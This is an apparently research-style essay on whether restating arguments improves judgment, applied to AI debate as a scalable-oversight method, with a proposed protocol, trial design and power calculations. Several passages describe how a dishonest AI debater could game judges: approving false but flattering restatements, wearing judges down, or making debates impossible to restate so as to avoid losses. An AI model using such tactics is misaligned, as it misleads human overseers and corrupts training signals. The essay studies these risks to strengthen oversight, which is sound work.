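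Teach-back, a practice in medicine, relies on restatement to reveal misunderstandings. For example, after explaining when to take a new tablet, a nurse asks the patient to explain it back in his own words. If he says he should take it whenever he feels dizzy, when he should take it every morning, his restatement has revealed a mistake, which the nurse corrects by explaining again. The nurse then asks him to restate it again.

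If patients who go through teach-back remember their instructions better than other patients, the reason might be that they put the instructions into their own words, or just that they heard them twice. To separate the two, researchers would need a comparison group that hears the explanation twice without restating it. To find out whether teach-back also makes patients better at judging what they have understood, researchers would have to ask patients to rate their own understanding before testing them.

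The psychologist Carl Rogers proposed a similar rule for arguments. Before replying, each person has to restate what the other has just said, to the other's satisfaction. If she gets it wrong, the other person tells her immediately, and she has to try again. This stops her from attacking a position that her opponent doesn't hold.

Rogers's rule tests whether a person knows what her opponent thinks, and she can know that without knowing whether the argument works. The honest debater would be satisfied with the judge's summary of the argument about the ice, which is accurate. Nothing in it shows that the judge would get the question about the stone wrong. To find that out, the debater would have to ask her why the ice above the surface doesn't raise the water level.

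A harder exercise is to argue for the other side so well that its supporters take you for one of them. A summary isn't enough, because supporters can raise objections that the original argument didn't mention. Someone who has only memorised the debater's sentences about ice would struggle when they asked about the stone. But the supporters can test her only on what they understand themselves. If they also think the ice above the surface is too small to matter, she can give that answer and pass.

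## Does discovering a gap in one's understanding improve the verdict?

Discovering a gap in her understanding could improve a judge's verdict or make it worse. Suppose the judge in the debate about the floating ice tries to explain why the part above the surface doesn't raise the water level, and notices that she can't. If she asks the honest debater and understands the reply, she will know why the glass doesn't overflow. If she can't ask, she may become less sure of her verdict, or change it because the dishonest debater has told her that the ice above the surface will melt and run into a glass that is already full. That explanation is wrong, but she can repeat it without getting stuck.

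### Explaining a policy

The best-known experiments on whether exposed ignorance changes people's opinions are about politics. In the first experiment of *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, such as a national flat tax and a higher retirement age. Each person then explained, step by step, how two of the policies would work. Afterward, their average rating of how well they understood those two policies fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7.

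People also rated their position on each policy from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour). The researchers measured extremity as the distance from the midpoint, from 0 to 3. Among the 87 people who stated their positions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28, equivalent to one person in eight moving one point towards the middle. Some of them might have felt obliged to tone down their answer after explaining badly, so the other 111 people stated their positions only afterwards, and their extremity averaged 1.19. People whose ratings of their own understanding fell further tended to be less certain of their positions, and less certain people held more moderate positions.

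The second experiment tested whether any hard thinking about a policy would do the same. 47 people explained how policies work, and 65 listed reasons for their positions. Listing reasons can be much easier, because someone can support a flat tax because it is fair without knowing how it would work. People's positions became more moderate after they explained policies but didn't change after they listed reasons. Self-rated understanding also fell slightly after listing reasons, mainly among people who couldn't think of any. However, the difference in moderation between the two groups was borderline statistically significant.

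In the third experiment, 92 people could give a 20-cent bonus to a group campaigning on the policy. Among those with the strongest initial views, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons.

Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran three preregistered replications, two of the second experiment (with 306 and 405 people) and one of the third (with 343). People again rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy, but their positions were no more moderate, and they favoured their own political side as much as before. For all but one of the key effects, the results also suggest that any true effect is too small for the original experiments to have had much chance of detecting. Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not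 Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found that people who had set out their understanding of a policy held more extreme positions.

Replication reproduced the fall in self-rated understanding but not the moderation of views. A judge may likewise admit that she understands an argument less well than she thought, yet stay just as sure of her verdict.

Political positions may be unusually hard to change this way, though. People often hold them because of their values, and failing to explain a mechanism gives them no reason to doubt a value. Other researchers have found that explaining moderates people's positions on issues they judge by consequences, but not on issues involving values they refuse to trade away. A judge deciding whether a glass will overflow has no such values at stake, so her verdict might be easier to change.

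### Moderate verdicts and correct ones

Even if the moderation had replicated, it wouldn't show that people had become more accurate. If someone's support for a flat tax falls from 7 to 5, she has become more moderate, but there is no agreed answer to compare her rating with. A debate question does have a right answer, so a judge who becomes less sure of her verdict moves closer to that answer if she was wrong and further from it if she was right.

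Suppose a judge is 90% sure of every verdict, and restating the arguments lowers her confidence to 70% without changing any verdict. The table shows her Brier score (lower is better).

| Share of her verdicts that are right | Brier score at 90% confidence | Brier score at 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.13 |

A debate judge who discovers a gap in her understanding may become less confident without changing any of her verdicts, in which case her accuracy stays the same. Suppose she was 80% confident in each verdict before the discovery. A small drop in confidence makes her better calibrated if fewer than 80% of her verdicts are right, and worse calibrated if more are.

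People tend to need this modesty most on questions they are bad at. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes an experiment in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people market reports on 12 stocks and asked whether each would rise or fall. People were right 47% of the time but were 65% confident on average. Overconfidence is greatest when people do no better than chance, and it shrinks as their accuracy rises towards 80%. A general drop in confidence would therefore probably have helped the debate readers in Carro and colleagues' experiment, who were right 58% of the time. It would have helped Michael and colleagues' judges less, because they were right 84% of the time and already fairly well calibrated.

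Changing the verdict is riskier than becoming less sure of it. Suppose a judge gets 70 debates out of 100 right, and restating the arguments makes her switch sides in a fifth of the debates she got right and a fifth of those she got wrong. She loses 14 correct verdicts and gains 6, which leaves her with 62. To break even, she has to switch about 2.3 times (70/30) as often when she is wrong as when she is right. That ratio is about 1.4 for a judge who starts at 58% and more than 5 for one who starts at 84%.

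A fairly good judge should therefore change a verdict because of doubt alone only if she doubts her wrong verdicts much more often than her right ones. Readers are only slightly better than chance at telling which texts they have understood. A judge whose doubts were no more accurate than that would do better to keep her verdicts and use the doubts to decide what to reread or ask about.

### Reasons against one's own answer

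Experiments on general-knowledge questions can measure accuracy directly. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people are overconfident because they mostly think of evidence for the answer they have chosen. They asked participants two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and had them state how likely their choice was to be correct, from 50% to 100%.

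In the first experiment, people answered ten questions normally. For another ten, they first wrote every reason they could find for and against each answer, including vague memories and gut feelings, and rated each reason's strength. In the second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one against it, or one of each. The table compares each group's answers with and without written reasons. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers.

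| What people wrote | People | Correct answers, without and with reasons | Overconfidence in points, without and with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 68 | 62.9%, then 66.9% | 9.1, then 2.8 |
| One reason for the chosen answer | 66 | 62.4%, then 62.2% | 9.8, then 9.4 |
| One reason against the chosen answer | 55 | 63.8%, then 65.3% | 7.4, then 5.2 |
| One reason of each kind | 68 | 64.5%, then 64.6% | 6.7, then 5.7 |

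Writing every reason removed most of the overconfidence. Writing one reason against the chosen answer improved calibration by a smaller but statistically significant amount, and writing one reason for it had no effect. Koriat and colleagues take this to mean that people think of supporting reasons without being asked.

These exercises made people's confidence more realistic, but the evidence that they also helped people choose better answers is much weaker. The four-point rise in the first row would be useful if it were real, but it wasn't statistically significant, and the second experiment gives it little support.

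If the results carry over to debates, a judge who restates only the argument that convinced her may gain little, because she is listing reasons for her own view. Restating the other side's argument might help more, but people found it hard to argue against themselves. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people in the third group because they had mostly written reasons for their own answer. The improvement in calibration remained significant with those people included.

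People who wrote one reason for their answer and one against it often made the second depend on the first. For example, someone might write that "Sabines" sounds Roman, then give as the reason against that they aren't certain it does. Another 44 people wrote a reason for each possible answer before choosing, and their calibration didn't improve either. A judge who restates both sides could similarly treat the losing argument as a minor qualification of the winning one.

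In the first experiment, people's confidence correlated with how strong they thought their first reason for the chosen answer was (r = 0.66), but not with how strong they thought their first reason for the rejected answer was (r = 0.00). Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write opposing reasons made people less confident in general, but that they still relied on the supporting reasons when deciding which answers to be surest of. A judge might then lower her confidence as much after writing out a weak objection as after writing out a strong one.

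*Known Unknowns* (2015) reports that much of the later research also traces overconfidence to people giving too much weight to evidence for the hypothesis they favour. In one of its examples, the Bush administration promoted the hypothesis before the Iraq war that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, and observers may have looked mainly for evidence supporting it. In a debate, the opponent supplies evidence for the alternative, which may be why Carro and colleagues' judges were less overconfident after a debate than after consultancy.

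Thinking of reasons one might be wrong doesn't always help. When researchers asked lawyers to list reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case, the lawyers' predictions were no better calibrated than before. This may be because lawyers have usually thought about how they could lose long before a researcher asks, or because they have too much invested in the case to take their own reasons seriously.

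### Judges who write before deciding

Legal judges say that an opinion "won't write" when they try to write down their reasoning and find that it isn't as sound as it seemed. They discover the gap while they can still change the verdict.

The legal scholar Zhuang Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested whether writing reasons first makes serving Chinese judges less biased. An earlier version in his dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), gives the details. The 145 judges read about a woman who was robbed by three men on a motorcycle. She chased them in her car to get her money back and hit the motorcycle, and one of the men later died. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence or manslaughter.

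Half of the judges also read that the woman was a government official and that the stolen money came from a bribe. A separate trial would deal with the bribe, so it should have made no difference to this one. Some judges decided straight away, some wrote reasons first, and some had to wait at least a minute before deciding.

| Procedure | Average sentence without the bribe | Average sentence with the bribe | Average confidence in the decision |
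|---|---|---|---|
| Decided straight away | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 71.6% |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 64.4% |
| Waited first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 65.7% |

The bribe added 1.3 years to the average sentence when judges decided straight away, and only about four months when they wrote reasons first. But this reduction was significant only at the 10% level, and neither procedure had a clear effect on how often judges convicted. The published article reports that writing reasons significantly reduced the bias.

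Having judges wait before deciding worked about as well as having them write reasons. Judges who wrote reasons took 322 seconds on average, those who waited took 284, and those who decided straight away took 206. The benefit may therefore have come from thinking for longer, in which case a debate judge could get it without restating anything.

A second case suggests that the judges weren't just giving more moderate sentences because they had lost confidence in general. A man had stolen from his co-workers, and half of the judges read that he had recently been in prison for theft, for which Chinese law requires a longer sentence. Learning this added roughly a year to the average sentence under all three procedures. So writing reasons reduced the effect of a fact that judges should have ignored, but not of one that they should have used.

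Confidence also didn't fall in the theft case. Liu argues that writing made judges less sure in the self-defence case because it brought their feelings about the woman into conflict with the law, and that the theft case involved no such conflict. The self-defence case may instead have been harder, so that judges found more to be unsure about the longer they thought. Liu also had no correct verdict to compare theirs with. He measured whether an irrelevant fact changed the sentence, and judges who ignore that fact could all still be wrong about self-defence.

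The benefit might not extend to people without legal training. In an experiment at Swedish municipal courts, 239 professional and 372 lay judges assessed how far an eyewitness's previous conviction affected his credibility. Bias fell slightly among the professionals when they gave reasons for and against, but it did not fall among the lay judges.

### What restating could cost

Writing can also help people defend a decision they have already made. In another of Liu's experiments, judges considered a poor man who had hit someone with his motorcycle while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital. The law required him to pay more than he could easily afford. Judges who wrote their reasons before deciding were more inclined to apply the law, and less confident in their decisions (56% compared with 69%), than those who decided first and wrote afterwards.

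Following the law isn't necessarily the right outcome in what *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) calls "hard cases", where a legal rule conflicts with what seems fair. But the order of verdict and reasons evidently mattered. In an experiment by Spamann and colleagues that Liu describes, judges wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict. Irrelevant facts about the defendant had influenced their verdicts, yet their reasons mentioned only precedent, policy and other legal considerations. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) likewise found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify biased decisions.

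Having somebody else write the reasons, as many judges have their clerks do, doesn't solve this. Liu found that it reinforced the judges' biases. A debate judge who asked an AI model to restate the arguments for her might reinforce her biases too, and she would lose the chance to find out what she couldn't explain.

Crawford and Ruscio did replicate one older finding, that people hold a belief more strongly after justifying it. A judge who has written that the ice above the surface is too small to matter could become attached to that explanation and resist the honest debater's correction. She would probably have less to defend if she restated the arguments before choosing a side. But as Koriat and colleagues note of their own experiment, people can still choose privately before they start writing.

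A judge might instead reject a true argument because she can't restate it. The honest debater's argument about the ice has several steps, while the dishonest debater needs only one sentence about water running into a full glass. If the judge treats her trouble restating the honest argument as a flaw in it, she will vote for the dishonest debater. Training would then reward debaters for arguments that are easy to restate, whether or not they are sound.

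*Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* (Humiston, 2023) raises the related concern that people who have just discovered how little they understand may be harder to persuade. This would protect a judge from a dishonest debater, but it could also stop an honest debater from changing the judge's mind when she is wrong.

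## How could restatement be built into debate and tested?

No published debate experiment seems to have made judges restate the arguments before ruling, so nobody knows whether doing so would improve their verdicts. The evidence from readers, students and courts can only suggest how to test this.

Some experiments come close to asking judges for a restatement. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges questioned the debaters for three rounds and then gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a written justification. But a judge can justify her verdict by writing that one debater had better sources, without restating either side's argument, and she will probably defend the side she has chosen. Michael and colleagues also asked judges to describe their strategies after the debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, propose recording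 judges' reasons together with the transcript and the evidence, which existing datasets rarely do. These would still be reasons for a verdict the judge has already reached.

Judges' accounts of their own strategies make restatement seem worth trying. After one experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 81% of the 16 judges who filled in a feedback form said they relied mostly on quotations. A quotation proves that the story contains certain words, but the judge still has to work out whether they support the answer, and she could skip that step without noticing.

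*n-Opposition theory to structure debates* (2009) describes people who picked a statement from a document, put it in their own words, then judged it and justified their judgment. There were no AI debaters, though, and someone can rephrase a single statement without saying how it supports another.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether seeing arguments for both answers helps people. In their preliminary experiment, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions with help from a chatbot. Those who also saw the chatbot's arguments for each answer got 73% right, and the others got 69%. The chatbot alone got 75%, so people who read both sides did no better than they would have by accepting its answers. Participants didn't have to restate the arguments.

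### A protocol

Suppose a judge has read the debate about the floating ice, where the dishonest debater says that the part above the surface will make the glass overflow. Before ruling, the judge could go through these steps:

1. The transcript disappears for a few minutes. The judge doesn't announce a provisional verdict, because she might feel she has to defend it.
2. She restates both arguments from memory, in random order.
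3. For each argument, she says why the disputed step follows from the earlier ones, or where she thinks it fails. She may also say that she can't tell.
4. She answers a question that neither debater has discussed but that their arguments should settle.
5. The transcript reappears. She compares it with what she wrote and asks the debaters about anything she couldn't explain.
6. She picks a winner and says how confident she is, or she abstains.

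The judge waits before restating the arguments because students who summarised texts after a delay judged their own understanding more accurately than those who summarised immediately. The judge restates both sides because people who wrote only a reason for their own answer did not become less overconfident.

For the fourth step, the question might be what each debater would expect if a spoon held the whole ice cube under the water while it melted. If the honest debater is right, the level falls, because the submerged cube pushes aside more than its own weight of water but melts into only its own weight. If the dishonest debater is right, the level stays the same, because no ice sticks out. The judge can answer for both without knowing who is right. If she has learned only that melting ice doesn't change the level, she will get the honest debater's answer wrong.

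Letting judges abstain when they can't restate the debate spares them from guessing, but it could also reward debaters for confusing them. Suppose training gives a debater 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 if the judge abstains. A dishonest debater that expects to lose does better by making the debate impossible to restate, scoring 0 instead of −1. Passing the debate to another judge would reduce this incentive, although the second judge might not be able to restate it either.

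The protocol also takes time. Sessions in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* lasted about 11 minutes on average, and if restating adds another 11, judges produce half as many verdicts in the same time. UK AISI doesn't include restatement in its list of open problems, but it raises the same trade-off there when it asks whether judges should have more time to reflect, given that they would then produce less training data.

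A supervisor could spend the time that restatement takes on extra judges instead. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 65% of the time. A restatement task that tripled each judge's time would therefore have to raise her accuracy by about five points to do as well. Judges who read the same debate tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the real benefit of adding judges is smaller.

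### Who should check the restatement?

The judge won't notice all the mistakes in her restatement, so somebody else should compare it with what the debater argued. The debater is the best source on what its argument meant, but its incentive to win could bias the comparison.

Suppose the judge restates the dishonest argument as "The ice above the surface isn't pushing any water aside yet, so it adds new water when it melts." The dishonest debater never gave this reason. It is false, but it sounds better than the original argument, so the debater has an incentive to approve it. The judge then thinks she has understood the argument, and finds it more convincing than before.

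She might instead write, "You're assuming that the ice above the surface adds water but the ice below doesn't shrink." This summary is fair and exposes the flaw. The dishonest debater can say she has misunderstood and make her rewrite the summary until it leaves out the assumption. If she has to satisfy the debater before she can continue, as in Rogers's rule for arguments, the debater can wear her down.

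| Who checks | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The debater who made the argument | Knows what it meant | Approves errors that help it and rejects fair summaries that hurt it |
| The opponent | Has a reason to report flattering errors | Approves weak versions of the argument and calls fair summaries too generous |
| A third person | Gains nothing from either verdict | May misunderstand the argument in the same way as the judge |
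| An AI model outside the debate | Is cheap and quick | May accept a fluent restatement, or share the debaters' blind spots if it is a copy of them |

Having both debaters check the restatement would probably work better than having only one check it. A mistake that could change the verdict hurts one of them, who then has a reason to report it. But both can also invent complaints. One way to limit this is to require a debater to quote the passage that the restatement contradicts, or to point to a claim in the restatement that appears nowhere in the transcript. A third person would then decide whether the complaint is justified. This should catch the invented reason about ice that isn't pushing water aside. It works less well for the fair summary, because debaters rarely state their assumptions and a quotation may not settle what they assumed.

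The third person shouldn't know the right answer to the debate. Otherwise, she might correct the judge more often on one side's argument than on the other's, and the judge could guess the answer from that.

Someone also has to grade the judge's answer to the question about the spoon. In an experiment, researchers can choose topics they understand and write the correct answers in advance. When people use debate to supervise AI on questions they can't answer themselves, each debater would have to state what its argument implies before seeing the judge's reply, and its opponent could challenge that statement.

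### A trial with four groups

To find out whether restating helps, researchers could assign judges at random to one of four groups.

| Group | What judges do before ruling | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No task | Nothing | Shows how well judges do without help |
| Extra reading time | Reread the transcript for as long as the full task takes | Shows whether time alone helps |
| Summary | Summarise both arguments from memory | Shows whether using their own words helps |
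| Step-by-step restatement | Also explain the disputed step and answer the new question | Shows whether explaining the steps adds anything |

The group with extra reading time is needed because Chinese judges who only waited before sentencing were about as unbiased as those who wrote reasons. Extra time might even do harm, since in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

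All four groups should judge the same debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* took a similar precaution by keeping the initial answer the same when it compared full debates with versions that stopped after the critic's opening, to measure what the later speeches contributed. Every group in the restatement trial should also get the same number of questions to the debaters. If only the judges who restated could ask extra questions, they might do better because of the replies rather than the restating.

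Researchers would need to measure several things separately:

- **Accuracy.** Judges who abstain should still say which answer they would have picked. Suppose a judge would get 60 of 100 debates right. After restating, she rules on 50, gets 35 of them right, and would have got 25 of the others right. Her accuracy on the debates she ruled on is 70%, but she still favours the right answer in only 60 of the 100. She has become better at choosing when to rule.
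- **Calibration.** Judges should divide 100% between the two answers, as Michael and colleagues' judges did.
- **Resolution.** Each person has to judge several debates, so that researchers can compare her confidence in her own right and wrong verdicts.
- **Comprehension.** After the verdict, every group answers new questions that depend on the arguments. People who haven't read the debate should try these questions first, and researchers should drop any that they can answer. The judges rate their own understanding before this test, which shows whether they overestimate it.

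The comprehension test has to come after the verdict. If the group with no task took it earlier, they might notice gaps in their understanding, and they would then no longer be judging without help.

More people may quit the groups that have to write, as seems to have happened when Meyers and colleagues asked people to explain devices. If everyone did a practice restatement first, reluctant people would leave before the groups form, but the practice could also make people in the group with no task less confident in their understanding. It would be safer to describe the work and the pay beforehand, and to report how many people left each group.

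### How many judges?

Suppose judges with no task are right 60% of the time and restating raises this to 70%. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With the usual 5% significance level and one debate per judge, the number of judges needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² = 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01 ≈ 353

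The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The terms in the second bracket measure how much right-or-wrong verdicts vary, and the denominator is the square of the difference. Four groups therefore need about 1,400 judges. If researchers compare the other three groups with the no-task group, and use a stricter significance level to allow for the three comparisons, they need about 470 judges per group. To detect a rise from 60% to only 65%, they need nearly 1,500 per group, even without that adjustment.

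These numbers are much larger than in existing experiments. Carro and colleagues had 507 people in five conditions, and had calculated that they needed at least 200, assuming a medium effect by the usual convention. Between two groups of judges, a medium effect would be a difference in accuracy of roughly 25 percentage points, which is more than anyone should expect from a writing task. With 90 judges per group, a trial would miss a real improvement in accuracy from 60% to 70% about seven times in ten.

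Researchers can recruit fewer judges if each decides several debates. But some people are better judges than others, so verdicts from the same person are somewhat correlated, and ten verdicts from one judge provide less information than one verdict from each of ten judges. The table assumes a correlation of 0.05 between one person's verdicts.

| Debates per judge | Judges per group | Verdicts per group |
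|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | 353 |
| 5 | 85 | 425 |
| 10 | 51 | 510 |
| 20 | 34 | 680 |

Recchia and colleagues used this approach in their main experiment. Over several weeks, they gave each of 106 people 48 questions on law, surgery and translation from the constructed language Lojban. They estimated that this design would have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four correct answers out of 48.

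The trial also needs many different debates. If everyone judged the same ten, one misleading debate could distort the result, just as one detective story could in the experiment that used only four.

### Separating self-knowledge from accuracy

If restating makes judges more accurate, their confidence will probably also be a better guide to which verdicts are right, even if they are no better at assessing themselves. This is because a judge with stronger evidence has more reason to be sure when she is right. A measure called meta-d′ accounts for this effect.

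It builds on d′, which measures how well a person distinguishes two possibilities. In a debate between answers A and B, the hit rate is how often the judge picks A when A is correct, and the false alarm rate is how often she picks A when B is correct. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A judge who picks A in 69% of the debates where it is correct and 31% of those where it isn't has a d′ of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0.

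The theory behind d′ assumes that a debate leaves the judge with an impression that favours one side, weakly or strongly. She picks that side, and is sure of her verdict if the impression is strong enough. For any d′, one can calculate how well her confidence should separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The table gives the results for two invented judges who base their confidence on all their evidence and need the same strength of impression to be sure.

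| d′ | Verdicts that are right | Sure when right | Sure when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 45% | 22% |
| 2 | 84% | 59% | 14% |

The more accurate judge's confidence better predicts when she is right, but both judges assess their own accuracy as well as their evidence allows.

Researchers calculate a judge's meta-d′ by finding the d′ that would normally go with her confidence. Suppose a judge is right 84% of the time but is sure of 45% of her right verdicts and 22% of her wrong ones. Her d′ is 2, but her confidence is only as informative as that of a judge whose d′ is 1, so her meta-d′ is 1 and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5. If restating raised both measures and left the ratio at 0.5, she would judge more accurately but have no better insight into her own verdicts. A higher ratio would mean she had become better at telling when she was wrong.

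Estimating meta-d′ takes many verdicts from each person. One proposal is to have debate judges rate every smaller claim as true or false and say how confident they are. Twenty debates with eight claims each would then provide 160 ratings per judge. These would give less information than ratings on 160 unrelated questions, because a judge who misreads one claim may also get the next three wrong. Rating every claim also makes judges examine each step, which could help the group given no other task and so hide the benefit of restating.

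The ratio is also unreliable for judges who do little better than chance. A judge who is right 52% of the time has a d′ of about 0.1, and dividing by a number this close to zero can turn a small change in confidence into a large change in the ratio.

Researchers could also measure meta-d′ for the comprehension questions by asking judges how sure they are of each answer. This would test whether judges can tell what they have understood, whereas meta-d′ for verdicts tests only whether they can tell when they have picked the right side.

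### Why a model's summary proves little

An AI judge could complete the whole protocol in seconds, and researchers already give AI judges somewhat similar instructions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) prompts the judge to explain its reasoning first, considering the strengths and weaknesses of the debaters' arguments. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) prompts the judge to present the arguments in their strongest form.

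Hiding the transcript gives a person time to forget its wording. But a model still has every word if the transcript is in its input, and may have nothing to restate if it isn't.

Even an accurate restatement is hard to interpret. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and write bad haikus for the same reason. So we can be fairly confident that someone who defines a haiku correctly will recognise one.

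Formally, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones, with *f*\* as the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a human can answer entirely correctly only if their interpretation is *f*\*. They say a model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation differs from *f*\*. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

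Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. The published failure rate for recognising examples is 55%, but it is scaled so that guessing would give a failure rate of 100%. The models gave the wrong answer about 28% of the time.

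The study didn't test people for comparison. The researchers say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, and they give examples. But people can also restate things they can't apply, like the judge who correctly summarised the argument about ice. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

They also tried requiring models to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. This only modestly improved how well a model's success predicted its answers to ten further questions. For an AI judge, one correct answer about the spoon in the protocol's fourth step may therefore be weak evidence too.

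A model may also restate a familiar argument instead of the one it has just read. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that eleven leading models often failed on slightly altered versions of well-known puzzles, sometimes repeating polished reasoning that fitted only the original. The argument about floating ice appears in many textbooks, so a model could explain it fluently even if the debater had left out a step. Researchers could test this by removing or changing a step in the transcript. If the restatement still includes the textbook step, the model hasn't accurately restated the debater's argument.

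### What debate does for AI judges

Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges on their science and technology questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Some judges answered normally, while others were told to hold a general belief about the topic, which was true for half of those judges and false for the rest. The table gives the accuracy of five commercial models before and after reading a debate. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

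| Judge | Answering normally | Instructed to hold a belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9%, then 90.4%* | 51.5%, then 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9%, then 96.0% | 52.5%, then 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8%, then 91.3% | 50.3%, then 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4%, then 84.9% | 53.8%, then 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3%, then 79.0% | 52.3%, then 50.8% |

Debate didn't significantly improve any of the three small open-source models tested. The accuracy of one, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy when answering normally also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

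The high starting scores suggest that the commercial models had learned many of the facts in training, so debate could add little. Human judges started much lower and had more to gain. The instructed beliefs lowered the models' starting scores but made the results harder to interpret. The prompt told judges to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than misunderstanding the debate. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 judges with false beliefs fell from 16.7% to 5.6% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

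AI judges given instructions of this kind are not always so inaccurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 69.8% for those without.

A trial of restatement for AI judges should therefore use questions whose answers the models can't have learned, such as questions about unpublished stories. It should also include several models, since debate helped some and harmed others. Collecting enough verdicts is easy, as Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 from AI judges, but even thousands of verdicts from one model wouldn't show how restatement affects other models.

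For the same reason, extra copies of a model aren't independent checkers of a restatement. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy that disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for copies in the majority. When the copies had to reach a consensus, those rates were 53.8% and 5.1%, and the group's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels with different models and personas from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues varied the models and personas together, so it isn't clear which made the difference.
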